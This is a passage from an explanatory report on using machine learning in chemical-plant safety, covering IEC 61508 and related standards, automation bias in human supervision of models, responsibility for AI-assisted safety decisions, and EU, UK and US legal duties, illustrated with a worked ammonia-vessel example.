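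The calculation assumes that the protections fail independently. Suppose instead that the model, the conventional controller and the alarm all use one level gauge, and that it sticks once a year while the level is rising (the gauge at Buncefield stuck far more often). All three then fail together, leaving only the shutdown, which has its own sensor. The vessel overfills 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years, about 80 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

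The safety argument also depends on the stop staying at its current setting. If managers move it to 40 cubic metres an hour to raise production, the time between the alarm and the shutdown falls from 90 minutes to nine, and engineers have to repeat the whole analysis.

### What the functional-safety standards allow

Functional safety standards, which concern equipment that must act correctly to keep people safe, already cover the conventional parts of this example. The main one is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its second edition, published in 2010, has little on machine learning, but it recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at integrity levels 2 to 4. According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, that edition is still current and the third should appear in early 2027.

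Voting on part 1 of the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) closed on 13 November 2026. The summary of changes lists a clarification on AI, but most of the detail will come from guidance outside the standard. IEC registered the final draft of part 3, on software, in June.

The new edition sorts software into technology classes. Class I is software that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. In the draft scope of part 1 published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to class I, and to class II only in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft's only provision for class III is that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that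 runs the software. BSI's draft of part 3 mentions all three classes without the same conditions, so plants should wait for the final text before relying on the distinction.

The current guidance is a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It describes methods and risks for three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in designing safety functions. As a technical report, it informs engineers but sets no requirements for certifying a product. TS 22440 is its successor and covers the same three uses, according to BSI. Work on TS 22440 continued in 2026, and the comment period for the committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April.

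In late 2026, a plant can therefore let a model adjust a flow while a conventional shutdown system protects the process, and apply IEC 61508 to the shutdown system as usual. A company that wants to put a class II model inside the shutdown system itself can consult a published report, but the requirements for that use are not yet complete.

### Machine learning in Norwegian barrier analysis

Norwegian law requires oil and gas companies to establish and maintain safety barriers as a connected whole. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who all work at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, propose analysing AI in the same way. They criticise some approaches for testing a model in isolation and others for being so comprehensive that companies would struggle to apply them. They also think many proposals rely too heavily on human oversight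 as the last barrier.

Equinor divides barriers into technical elements, such as a shut-off valve, and operational elements, which are safety-critical tasks that people perform. An AI system can be a technical element, for instance when it shuts down equipment. It can also affect how well other elements work, for instance when it checks the condition of a valve or helps an operator diagnose an alarm flood. For each role, analysts consider technical problems such as drift, interaction problems such as excessive trust, and organisational problems such as loss of skill or unclear responsibilities.

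The proposal is a framework without test results, and according to the paper, companies still need practical tools to apply it. Its main advantage is that it draws attention to models that never act on the plant but still strengthen or weaken a safety barrier.

Suppose the shut-off valve in the ammonia example develops a hidden fault at a rate of 0.04 per year, and crews test it once a year. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the valve fails when needed is about

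0.04 × 1/2 = 0.02,

the one in 50 used earlier. A company installs a model that watches the valve and, trusting it, extends the interval between tests to three years. If the model detects nothing, the probability rises to 0.04 × 3/2 = 0.06, and the leak scenario becomes three times as frequent. If the model immediately detects two thirds of the faults and crews repair them, the remaining third gives 0.0133 × 3/2 = 0.02. The model therefore has to catch two thirds of the faults just to leave the plant as safe as it was before.

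## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

When a monitor rejects a model's output, or a model refers a doubtful case, a control-room operator usually makes the decision. Many safety arguments also depend on the operator noticing errors that no monitor has caught. Psychologists were studying whether people can do this long before control rooms had neural networks, and much of what they found is discouraging.

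### What a supervisor can add

Suppose a gas detector beside the ammonia pipe reads zero all afternoon, and a model predicts no leak. The operator may remember that painters wrapped the detector in plastic that morning. Nobody entered this in a database, so the model's inputs don't include it. An operator might also have good reason to postpone a start-up when every reading is normal, for example because a school is holding its sports day on the other side of the fence.

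People can also improvise, as the pilots of Flight 243 did. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) write that plants typically leave recovery from an alarm to the operator because alarms can have so many different causes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, although few of the engineers' procedures, training courses and automatic systems would work without it. For example, a procedure may tell a technician to close a valve but not what to do if the handwheel comes off.

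This is a good reason to have capable people at a plant, but it isn't evidence that they will notice a model's mistakes. Someone who handles emergencies well may still not realise that one has begun.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, but then leave the operator to watch over the automated parts and do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed this out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her paper is mainly about process plants, but most of its argument applies equally well to machine learning.

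Bainbridge worried that operators would lose their skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it settles quickly, while inexperienced operators overshoot and the process swings around the target. Someone who has only watched an automatic system for years may have become inexperienced again, and will usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual control that their successors would never acquire. At Yokkaichi, adjusting the valves by hand gave the operators some 35,000 rounds of practice a year between them, but newcomers now get very little.

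Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators about to take over manual control might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. With the mechanical stop on the ammonia vessel's inlet valve, the operator had 90 minutes to respond to an alarm, which is long enough, but without it only four and a half. Even the five to ten minutes of warning that Honeywell claims for its assistant would be short.

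Operators' attention also fades. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Too many alarms also overwhelm the operator, as in the ammonia unit's alarm floods.

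Automatic control can hide a fault even from someone who is paying attention. Suppose the ammonia vessel normally passes 20 cubic metres an hour and starts to leak another 1.5. The controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the level stays at 2 metres. The mechanical stop limits the inflow to 22 cubic metres an hour, so the level falls only when the leak exceeds 2 cubic metres an hour. Until then, an operator watching the level sees nothing wrong. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to also monitor unusual movements of this kind.

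Her most basic objection is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, its operators have no good way to tell which of those decisions to reject.

Some of Bainbridge's evidence is thin. Her example of a plant where managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching to manual control is a single anecdote. The half-hour limit comes from tasks in which people did little but watch, so it may not apply exactly to operators, who have other work to do. She does not conclude that plants should do without people. She considers people impressive problem solvers when they have enough time, and thinks the public would not accept a high-risk plant with no human role.

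Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, is more critical of rules that require human supervision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 40 such policies and argues that people cannot provide the supervision they require. He argues that the rules therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can justify adopting a poor algorithm by saying that a person will check it. Similarly, a plant manager who would not let a leak detector that misses 10% of leaks run alone might accept it with an operator supervising, without asking how many of the missed leaks the operator catches.

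Green writes about government decisions, and an official reviewing a stack of cases works under different conditions from an operator monitoring a live plant. But both may have too little time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his observation that people who check automated decisions, such as those made by Gmail's spam protection, often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

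### When two checks fail together

Automation bias is the tendency, for lack of adequate checking, to follow a machine's advice or miss what it does not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both kinds of error from settings such as aviation and monitoring tasks. It attributes the bias partly to a preference for mental shortcuts, and partly to people overlooking signs of error or believing the system's judgement is better than their own.

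Missing what the machine does not flag can do the most damage at a plant, because nothing then prompts anyone to act. Suppose a model misses 1% of dangerous conditions and an operator working alone misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Adding the operator has made missed dangers ten times rarer. But an operator who sees a screen with no warnings may stop looking for trouble. If the operator misses 80% of the dangers that the model has failed to flag, the share that both miss is

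0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008,

or 0.8%, which is hardly better than the model alone.

The second number has to be the operator's miss rate for only the dangers that the model misses. This rate can be high even without automation bias, because whatever confuses the model, such as the slow leak behind a steady level, may confuse people too.

An operator who can dismiss warnings may even make things worse. Suppose the operator dismisses 2% of the model's correct warnings as false alarms. The results for 10,000 dangerous conditions are then as follows:

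| Who decides | Dangers missed |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 1,000 |
| Model alone | 100 |
| Both, with independent errors | 10 |
| Both, if the operator misses 80% of what the model misses | 80 |
| Both, if the operator also dismisses 2% of correct warnings | 278 |

The last figure is the 80 dangers that both miss plus 2% of the 9,900 that the model flags. An operator who dismisses warnings isn't necessarily careless, since anyone would learn to doubt alarms like those in the earlier example of a rare precursor, where about eleven of every twelve were false. Engineers can prevent this kind of loss by letting the operator add to the model's warnings but not cancel them, though the plant then has to respond to every false alarm.

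The 80% figure is invented, and a real plant would struggle to measure its own. The plant could estimate its figure to within about 14 percentage points from 30 of the model's misses. But if the model misses one danger in 100, it would take 3,000 real dangers to produce that many. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments and simulators.

### Experiments in a simulated control room

The closest experiment to plant work comes from a European research project, Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems. Amazu and colleagues asked 92 people to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process, and their average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups:

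- The first had paper procedures and unranked alarms.
- The second had ranked alarms.
- The third had ranked alarms and could read the procedures on the screen.
- The fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

In two scenarios, a fault threatened the pressure in the methanol tank. Participants with AI support reacted faster and restored the pressure sooner than those given only ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. When the tank's main nitrogen supply failed, the participants with AI support also avoided more of the serious consequences.

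In the other scenario, a cooling fault set off an alarm flood, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Those with AI support acknowledged more alarms, but the researchers found no other significant difference. The researchers write in their discussion that recovery was faster in every scenario, but they did not measure recovery time in the flood. These two groups had 21 people each after exclusions, so the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result does not suggest that AI advice would solve the problem of alarm floods.

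Ranking the alarms, which requires no machine learning, seemed to help more. During the flood, participants with ranked alarms were less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm than those without. But the researchers made 31 comparisons between those two groups, of which one or two would look significant by chance alone, and this result was not among the clearest.

The experiment compared levels of support but did not compare good advice with bad, so it cannot show whether people would have noticed a wrong diagnosis. Even the faster reactions are ambiguous, because a participant who followed correct advice without thinking would have done as well as one who checked it.

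The design of such an assistant may discourage operators from checking its diagnoses. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a similar simulator, in which the software identifies the root cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounds. Participants who agree with the suggestion acknowledge it and then follow its steps. This saves time, but participants see the software's diagnosis before they have any reason to form their own. A better test of supervision would use experienced operators and include some faults that the software misdiagnoses and others that it doesn't report.

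### Do people and AI do better together?

Far more experiments have been done outside control rooms. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 measurements of how well people, AI systems and the two together performed. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

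Martech Zone, a marketing site, reports an average shortfall of about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23). The site wrongly adds that combinations did worse than either member alone, when the shortfall is relative to the better member. If an AI system gets 90% of cases right, people get 80% and the combination gets 85%, the combination is worse than the AI but better than the people. The same combination may therefore improve results at a plant that gives its operators an AI assistant, but worsen them at a plant that adds an operator to check an AI system.

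According to MIT Sloan (2024), combinations of people and AI often fell short in decision-making tasks and showed more promise in creative ones. On this evidence, people and AI are better used together to draft a hazard study than to decide whether an alarm is real. MIT Sloan also reports that combinations tended to succeed where people outperformed the AI alone. Models have improved a great deal since June 2023, so there may now be fewer such tasks.

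These averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. A supervisor who makes a system slightly less accurate on ordinary cases could still be worth having if she prevents one explosion in 30 years. The averages don't show whether she would.

Experiments in which some of the advice is wrong, deliberately or accidentally, address this question more directly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the percentage was above or below 25%. They corrected 29 mistakes but abandoned 38 correct judgements, so on this measure they made nine more errors with the advice than alone.

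The experts showed automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But many of those assessments gave them no chance to make this error, because the AI's advice was right or their own estimate was already wrong. If the AI had contradicted a correct judgement only 100 times, for example, the experts would have wrongly followed it in 38% of those cases. Time pressure did not make the errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger.

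*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. At a plant, rejecting correct advice would mean dismissing warnings, the error that did the most damage in the table above. Cadets have some relevant training but aren't experienced officers, and the experiment did not test whether people miss dangers that the system does not flag.

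The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people labelling data with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If control-room operators can accept a recommendation with one click but have to fill in a form to reject it, they will probably accept some wrong recommendations just because rejecting them takes more work.

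Professionals seem to be less susceptible. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did work like their own, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. (The survey's subgroups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the exact numbers are doubtful.)

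This is a fair reason to expect more of trained operators than of people doing online tasks for small payments. But a short experiment with many cases does not reproduce the years of reliable operation that may come before a model's first serious mistake at a plant. Operators have a strong incentive to prevent an explosion, but by then they may have seen the model be right thousands of times.

### Can explanations help?

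Paltrinieri hopes that explainable outputs will help people use models well. They could have helped with the earlier leak model, which predicted with near certainty that there was no leak when its temperature sensor failed and read 60°C. An explanation such as "no leak, because the temperature is 60°C" would accurately describe the model's reasoning, and an operator who knows that the pipe never gets that hot would immediately see the mistake.

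Most useful models take in many more readings and combine them in less obvious ways. Adelard states that current AI technologies cannot meaningfully explain why they produced a particular output, though it expects that research could change this. The claim is too sweeping, and Adelard itself notes that some models, such as decision trees, are easier to explain. A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the pressure is above 12 bar, and an operator can follow the answers to the result.

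Developers can list the readings that most influenced a large neural network's output, but the list is usually approximate. A language model can explain its answer fluently, but the explanation may be no more reliable than the answer. A convincing but wrong explanation could do more harm than no explanation, because it gives the operator a reason to stop checking.

The survey covers explainable AI, so its count of nine studies out of 13 suggests that explanations don't reliably prevent automation bias. The count doesn't show how much worse people would have done without explanations.

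Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if an operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is not the most efficient way. Suppose a decision tree misses 100 of 1,000 dangers and a neural network misses only 50. If operators can follow the tree well enough to catch 60 of its misses but catch only 10 of the network's, 40 dangers go undetected with either model. The tree is then as safe as the network despite being less accurate, and it is safer if operators catch more than 60 of its misses.

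Bainbridge cites memory research suggesting that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. An operator whose screen always supplies a clear explanation might therefore learn less about the plant and have less knowledge to draw on when the screen is wrong.

### How much supervision a task allows

Adelard names three main factors that determine how much human supervision a system needs and what form it can take: how critical the function is, how independently the system acts, and what its interface lets people see and ask.

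In the ammonia unit, a model that trims a flow within hard limits is relatively easy to supervise because its errors develop slowly, a conventional shutdown system backs it up, and the valve position is easy to display. Occasional checks by an operator are probably enough. A model that restarts the whole unit is much harder to supervise, because each action may look reasonable while the overall plan is wrong. Adelard expects people to supervise highly autonomous systems mainly after the fact, through logs, trends and audits, and suggests reducing a system's autonomy if that isn't enough.

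Human supervision adds little to a protective system that must act within seconds. Bainbridge argues that the response in such cases must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. She adds that the process should not be built if engineers cannot achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Adelard also distinguishes three arrangements. People can be "in command" of a system that acts only on request, "in the loop" to approve its important decisions, or "on the loop" to watch and intervene. It considers "in the loop" the most realistic for nuclear sites, and "in command" suitable for more critical uses and for trial periods. The Yokkaichi project moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop" when the engineers connected the model to the valves.

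Supervisors need authority to act as well as information. Adelard divides error handling into stages, starting with a vague concern that something may be wrong, long before anyone knows the cause. It wants operators to challenge the system at that first stage, even if an investigation then finds no fault. During the Yokkaichi trial, some operators phoned to ask whether they were allowed to stop the model, which wastes time in the first few minutes of an upset.

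### Keeping supervisors able to intervene

One remedy is for people to make their own judgement before they see the machine's. This should make the two checks more independent, and a record of their disagreements would show where each tends to go wrong. But the pathologists and the cadets gave their own answers first, and some still abandoned correct ones after seeing the machine's advice. Neither result shows how much worse they would have done if they had seen it from the start.

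The remedy also takes time. If an operator needs three minutes to form a view of each alarm, six alarms an hour take a manageable 18 minutes, but a flood of ten alarms in ten minutes requires 30 minutes of work. The remedy therefore suits maintenance planning and hazard studies better than emergencies.

Adelard describes a similar arrangement in which the operator does the task, the software raises an alert only if it disagrees, and the operator then makes the final decision. This keeps people in practice, although Adelard warns that they may come to rely on the software to catch their mistakes. The arrangement also saves no labour, so it will be less attractive to a company short of operators.

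*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding the machine's doubtful advice reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives. A plant that refers doubtful cases to its operators should therefore check whether they miss more real dangers.

Drills that include wrong advice would give operators practice in catching errors. Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often in real operation to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Simulator drills avoid some of this danger if the advice is also right in many of them. Otherwise operators may learn to reject all advice.

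Drills can also supply the number missing from the dependence calculation. Suppose 12 operators each face five simulated dangers that the model fails to flag, and they miss 48 of the 60. Their miss rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or more if some operators are consistently better than others. The miss rate in real work is probably higher, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

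Bainbridge suggests that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impractical. At Yokkaichi, where the model uses 40% less steam than manual control, one manual hour in every eight would reduce the saving to 35%. That seems a small loss if the practice keeps operators competent.

Operators can learn the basic behaviour of a process on a very simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggests these remedies but does not report trials of them.

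People can also supervise a model before and after it runs. Engineers who choose its limits and managers who review its errors every month have the time that operators lack during an upset. They can't stop a leak in progress, and they may share the developers' assumptions, but they can decide which tasks operators should not be expected to do.

Green (2021) proposes something similar for governments. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human supervision it relies on works. The public would then review the agency's case before it could use the algorithm. At the ammonia unit, the first step would prevent the company from multiplying 1% by 10% and claiming that only 0.1% of dangers get past both the model and the operator. Given the drill results above, it would have to claim 0.8% and design the rest of the plant's protections accordingly.

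## Who is responsible for a safety decision made with machine learning?

Suppose a model misses an ammonia leak, and the control-room operator, who sees no warning, misses it too. Someone who asks who was responsible may mean any of three things:

- who had the task of watching for leaks
- who has to explain the decisions that led to the accident and accept criticism for them (who is answerable)
- who has to pay compensation or face punishment (who is liable)

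Responsibility for safety can be split between parties even when no computer is involved. If a company hires a contractor to inspect its pipes, the contractor is responsible for doing the inspection. The company still has to explain its choice of contractor to the neighbours, and it may have to pay them if a pipe bursts.

A machine can take over a task, but not the answerability or liability for it. A model owns nothing, so it cannot pay a fine, and an explanation it generates does not commit anyone to doing better. When a company gives a task to a model, answerability and liability therefore either stay with people or, as one well-known argument holds is possible, disappear.

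### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines will increasingly cause harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. His argument has five main steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, and so gives control to the user. The user is responsible while the machine follows the specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.
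3. A learning machine changes with experience, and nobody can read what it has learned from the numbers inside it. Neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine either, because it has more information than they do or acts too fast. One of his examples is the computer that controls a nuclear power plant.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

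One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation.

The third step is weaker for most industrial models than for the lift, because developers usually freeze a model before they install it. Adelard thinks that showing a continuously learning system to be safe is likely to be infeasible in most cases, so it mostly considers models whose training has ended. Engineers can test a frozen model knowing that it will not change afterwards. They still cannot predict every output, so freezing the model only reduces the gap.

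### What designers and managers can still answer for

The main reply to Matthias is that people can control whether to use a machine, and what stands behind it, without being able to predict each thing it does. Suppose tests show that a model catches 95 of every 100 leaks. Nobody knows which leaks it will miss, but anyone who has read the results knows that it will miss about one in 20. If a company installs it at 50 sites, each with a leak every two years, the company should expect

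50 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.25

missed leaks a year. Its managers cannot then describe a missed leak as unforeseeable. They have to explain why they thought the remaining protections were enough.

Matthias argues that a statistic such as "97% of lifts run close to their best performance" does not settle who is responsible, because it does not rule out errors. He is right that a known error rate does not show that anyone did anything wrong on the day of a failure. But relief valves also have a known failure rate, and an engineer who installs one where the plant needs two is responsible for that choice, even though nobody could have predicted when the valve would fail.

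He also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly describing its dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer alternative. In safety management, a safer alternative often exists. For example, the automatic shutdown at the very high level needs no machine learning, so a company that replaced it with a model could not claim that it had no choice.

This reply doesn't cover a kind of error that nobody had reason to expect, like the cracks on Flight 243. If everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias accepts that this can happen without machine learning. He writes that if a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Machine learning probably makes such cases more common, because more people can truthfully say that they did not know what the system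 would do. They still have a duty to explain why they relied on something they did not understand.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the wrong person taking the blame may be a greater danger than nobody taking it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human supervisor of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crushes in a collision to protect the driver. In this comparison, the supervisor absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

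Her industrial example is the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Control-room operators shut off pumps that were supplying emergency cooling water, and the plant would have fared much better had they left the pumps running. No instrument directly showed them the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged on the night of the accident, and had told staff to take shortcuts when testing valves. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission identified systemic problems, but it too wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

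Elish also describes how certification can create a crumple zone. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. All 228 people on board died. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so after an accident like this, only the pilot can be found to have failed. The same could happen at a plant if a vendor sold a leak detector on the condition that an operator supervise it.

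Elish does not claim that this always happens. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and its manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the press reported them.

Her few cases show that people can blame the wrong person, but not how often they do. The cases concern public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than court decisions. The two she treats in most detail, Three Mile Island and Flight 447, did not involve machine learning. The operators at Three Mile Island did make mistakes, but she argues that these got more attention than the mistakes of the people who had designed the control room and neglected the maintenance.

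### Does responsibility require the power to intervene?

People can be responsible for a machine even if they cannot intervene while it runs, as a few examples show. Some people conclude otherwise because it seems unfair to blame operators for an accident they could not have stopped, but that unfairness supports only a weaker conclusion.

Blame depends on whether a person had a reasonable opportunity to act at some point, not necessarily at the moment of the accident. An engineer who set a model's decision threshold may have left the company by the time the model misses a leak. She can no longer intervene, but she could have chosen a different threshold, and it is fair to ask her why she did not. Similarly, a manager who removes the stop button cannot later use its absence as an excuse, because people could then escape responsibility by giving up control.

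Besides a stop button, an operator needs information that something is wrong, time to use that information, and permission to act. It is unfair to blame an operator for failing to diagnose an unfamiliar fault if there are only a few minutes between the alarm and the automatic shutdown.

The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test for such cases, which is to consider whether another competent person in the same position would have acted differently. In the invented drill described earlier, operators missed 80% of the dangers that the model had failed to flag. An operator who misses a similar danger at work has done what her colleagues usually do, so the company learns something about the job it gave her but very little about her.

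Liability to pay compensation requires even less control. British law makes the company licensed to run a nuclear site liable for nuclear damage to its neighbours whether or not it was at fault. This ensures that injured people have someone to claim from, and that the business which profits from the reactor also bears its risks. A legislature could close the financial part of Matthias's gap in the same way, without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

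### Justifying a risk to the people who bear it

Some safety decisions put people at risk who had no part in the decision. The people in the building downwind of the ammonia pipe did not choose to live with a possible leak, and most of the profit from the plant goes to others. Many philosophers hold that imposing such a risk is acceptable only if someone can justify it to the people exposed. In T. M. Scanlon's version of this view, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject every set of principles that would permit it.

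To justify a risk, somebody has to give reasons, listen to objections, and change the decision if an objection is good. In the earlier example, a company that counted only its own losses set a decision threshold about 30 times higher than one that also counted ten neighbours' deaths. A neighbour can reasonably ask why the company left those deaths out. The company has to answer, because it set the threshold that the model applies.

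People who live near a plant need someone who has the authority to change a safety decision and who will face some consequence for breaking a promise to them. An advocate of delegation could object that a language model can also generate reasons, and might answer more questions than a plant manager would. Its explanations might well help neighbours understand the decision, but a model that cannot change the threshold it explains is not the decision-maker.

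A stronger objection is that companies often fail to justify their decisions now. Neighbours may get no more of an explanation from a consultant's spreadsheet and a manager's signature than they would from a model. This is a good criticism of current practice, but it shows only that the neighbours already lack an explanation they are owed. The argument also allows machines to do a good deal of the work. If a public authority sets a limit openly after hearing the people affected, software can check thousands of scenarios against it, because the authority can defend the limit.

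### The company's legal duties

European, British and American law all place the main duty on the company. In the European Union, Article 5 of Seveso III, *General obligations of the operator*, requires it to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. The company must also be able to prove at any time that it has done so. (The "operator" in the directive is the company that runs the site, not a person in the control room.)

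Article 10 of the same European Union directive requires an upper-tier site's safety report to demonstrate that the company has identified its major-accident hazards and possible scenarios. A company may use a model to find the scenarios, but if the model misses a possible explosion, the company's own report is incomplete.

British employers must protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable" under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Under a 1949 court ruling about a coal mine, this means they must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

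The example of the leaking ammonia pipe, which causes an average of 0.00005 deaths a year, shows how a prediction can affect this duty. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, eliminating the leak is worth £100 a year, or £2,500 over 25 years. Suppose that a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it is more than ten times the benefit, although the law sets no such figure. The company would then have to spend up to £25,000 to eliminate the leak. If a new model estimated that the leak was ten times rarer, the limit would fall to £2,500.

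The model's error could therefore save the company money but put the neighbours at greater risk. The neighbours have some protection because the burden of proof is on the company, which would have to defend the model's estimate in court. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, also does not accept this kind of calculation as a reason to fall below established good practice.

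In the United States, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm to employees. Commentary in the National Law Review concludes that an employer cannot hand this duty to a vendor or an algorithm. It also notes that OSHA, the federal safety agency, has issued no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes.

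Safety rules that predate AI still apply to its use. OSHA's process safety standard covers sites with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of anhydrous ammonia and requires the employer to assess a change in technology or procedures before making it. Installing a model that changes how operators respond to alarms would probably count as such a change. The Clean Air Act places a general duty on the owners of such sites to prevent accidental releases, which also protects people living nearby.

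### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for companies that supply or use "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, supervisors must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
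- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company would therefore have to make clear beforehand whether operators may stop the model. Some operators at Yokkaichi did not know whether they were allowed to.

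Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on how many errors supervisors may miss. A supplier could provide a stop button, a clear display and a warning about automation bias, and operators might still miss 80% of the dangers that the model fails to flag. The article requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which gives a regulator grounds to ask for evidence of how many dangers operators miss, but it does not specify what evidence would be enough.

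Many systems in a chemical plant will not count as high-risk under the Act. One of the two main ways an industrial system can qualify is as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A fertiliser plant does not clearly fall into any of these categories, even if it holds enough ammonia to endanger a town.

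An AI system also qualifies if it is a product covered by certain European product laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent assessment before sale. These laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. A model inside a device that protects a vessel from overpressure could therefore well qualify, but a model that ranks maintenance jobs probably would not.

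The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both the definition of a safety component and the dates. The new definition excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or user assistance, where these do not concern safety. But a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, suppliers should therefore consider how a product could realistically fail as well as its stated purpose.

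This makes physical containment legally relevant. A model that trims the flow into the ammonia vessel to save energy can reasonably be classed as an optimiser if a mechanical stop makes its errors harmless. That classification is much harder to defend if the model could overfill the vessel.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, so as of December 2026 neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. When they start to apply, the articles will generally not cover a high-risk system already on the market until its design changes significantly. A company that buys an overpressure model in early 2028 could therefore run it for years without having to meet the Act's oversight requirements, although Seveso III would apply from the first day.

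### Machinery and product liability

Under the Omnibus, the European Commission must write requirements equivalent to Article 14 into the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive in January 2027. These requirements will cover AI in machines such as compressors and industrial robots, so Article 14 will not apply to it directly.

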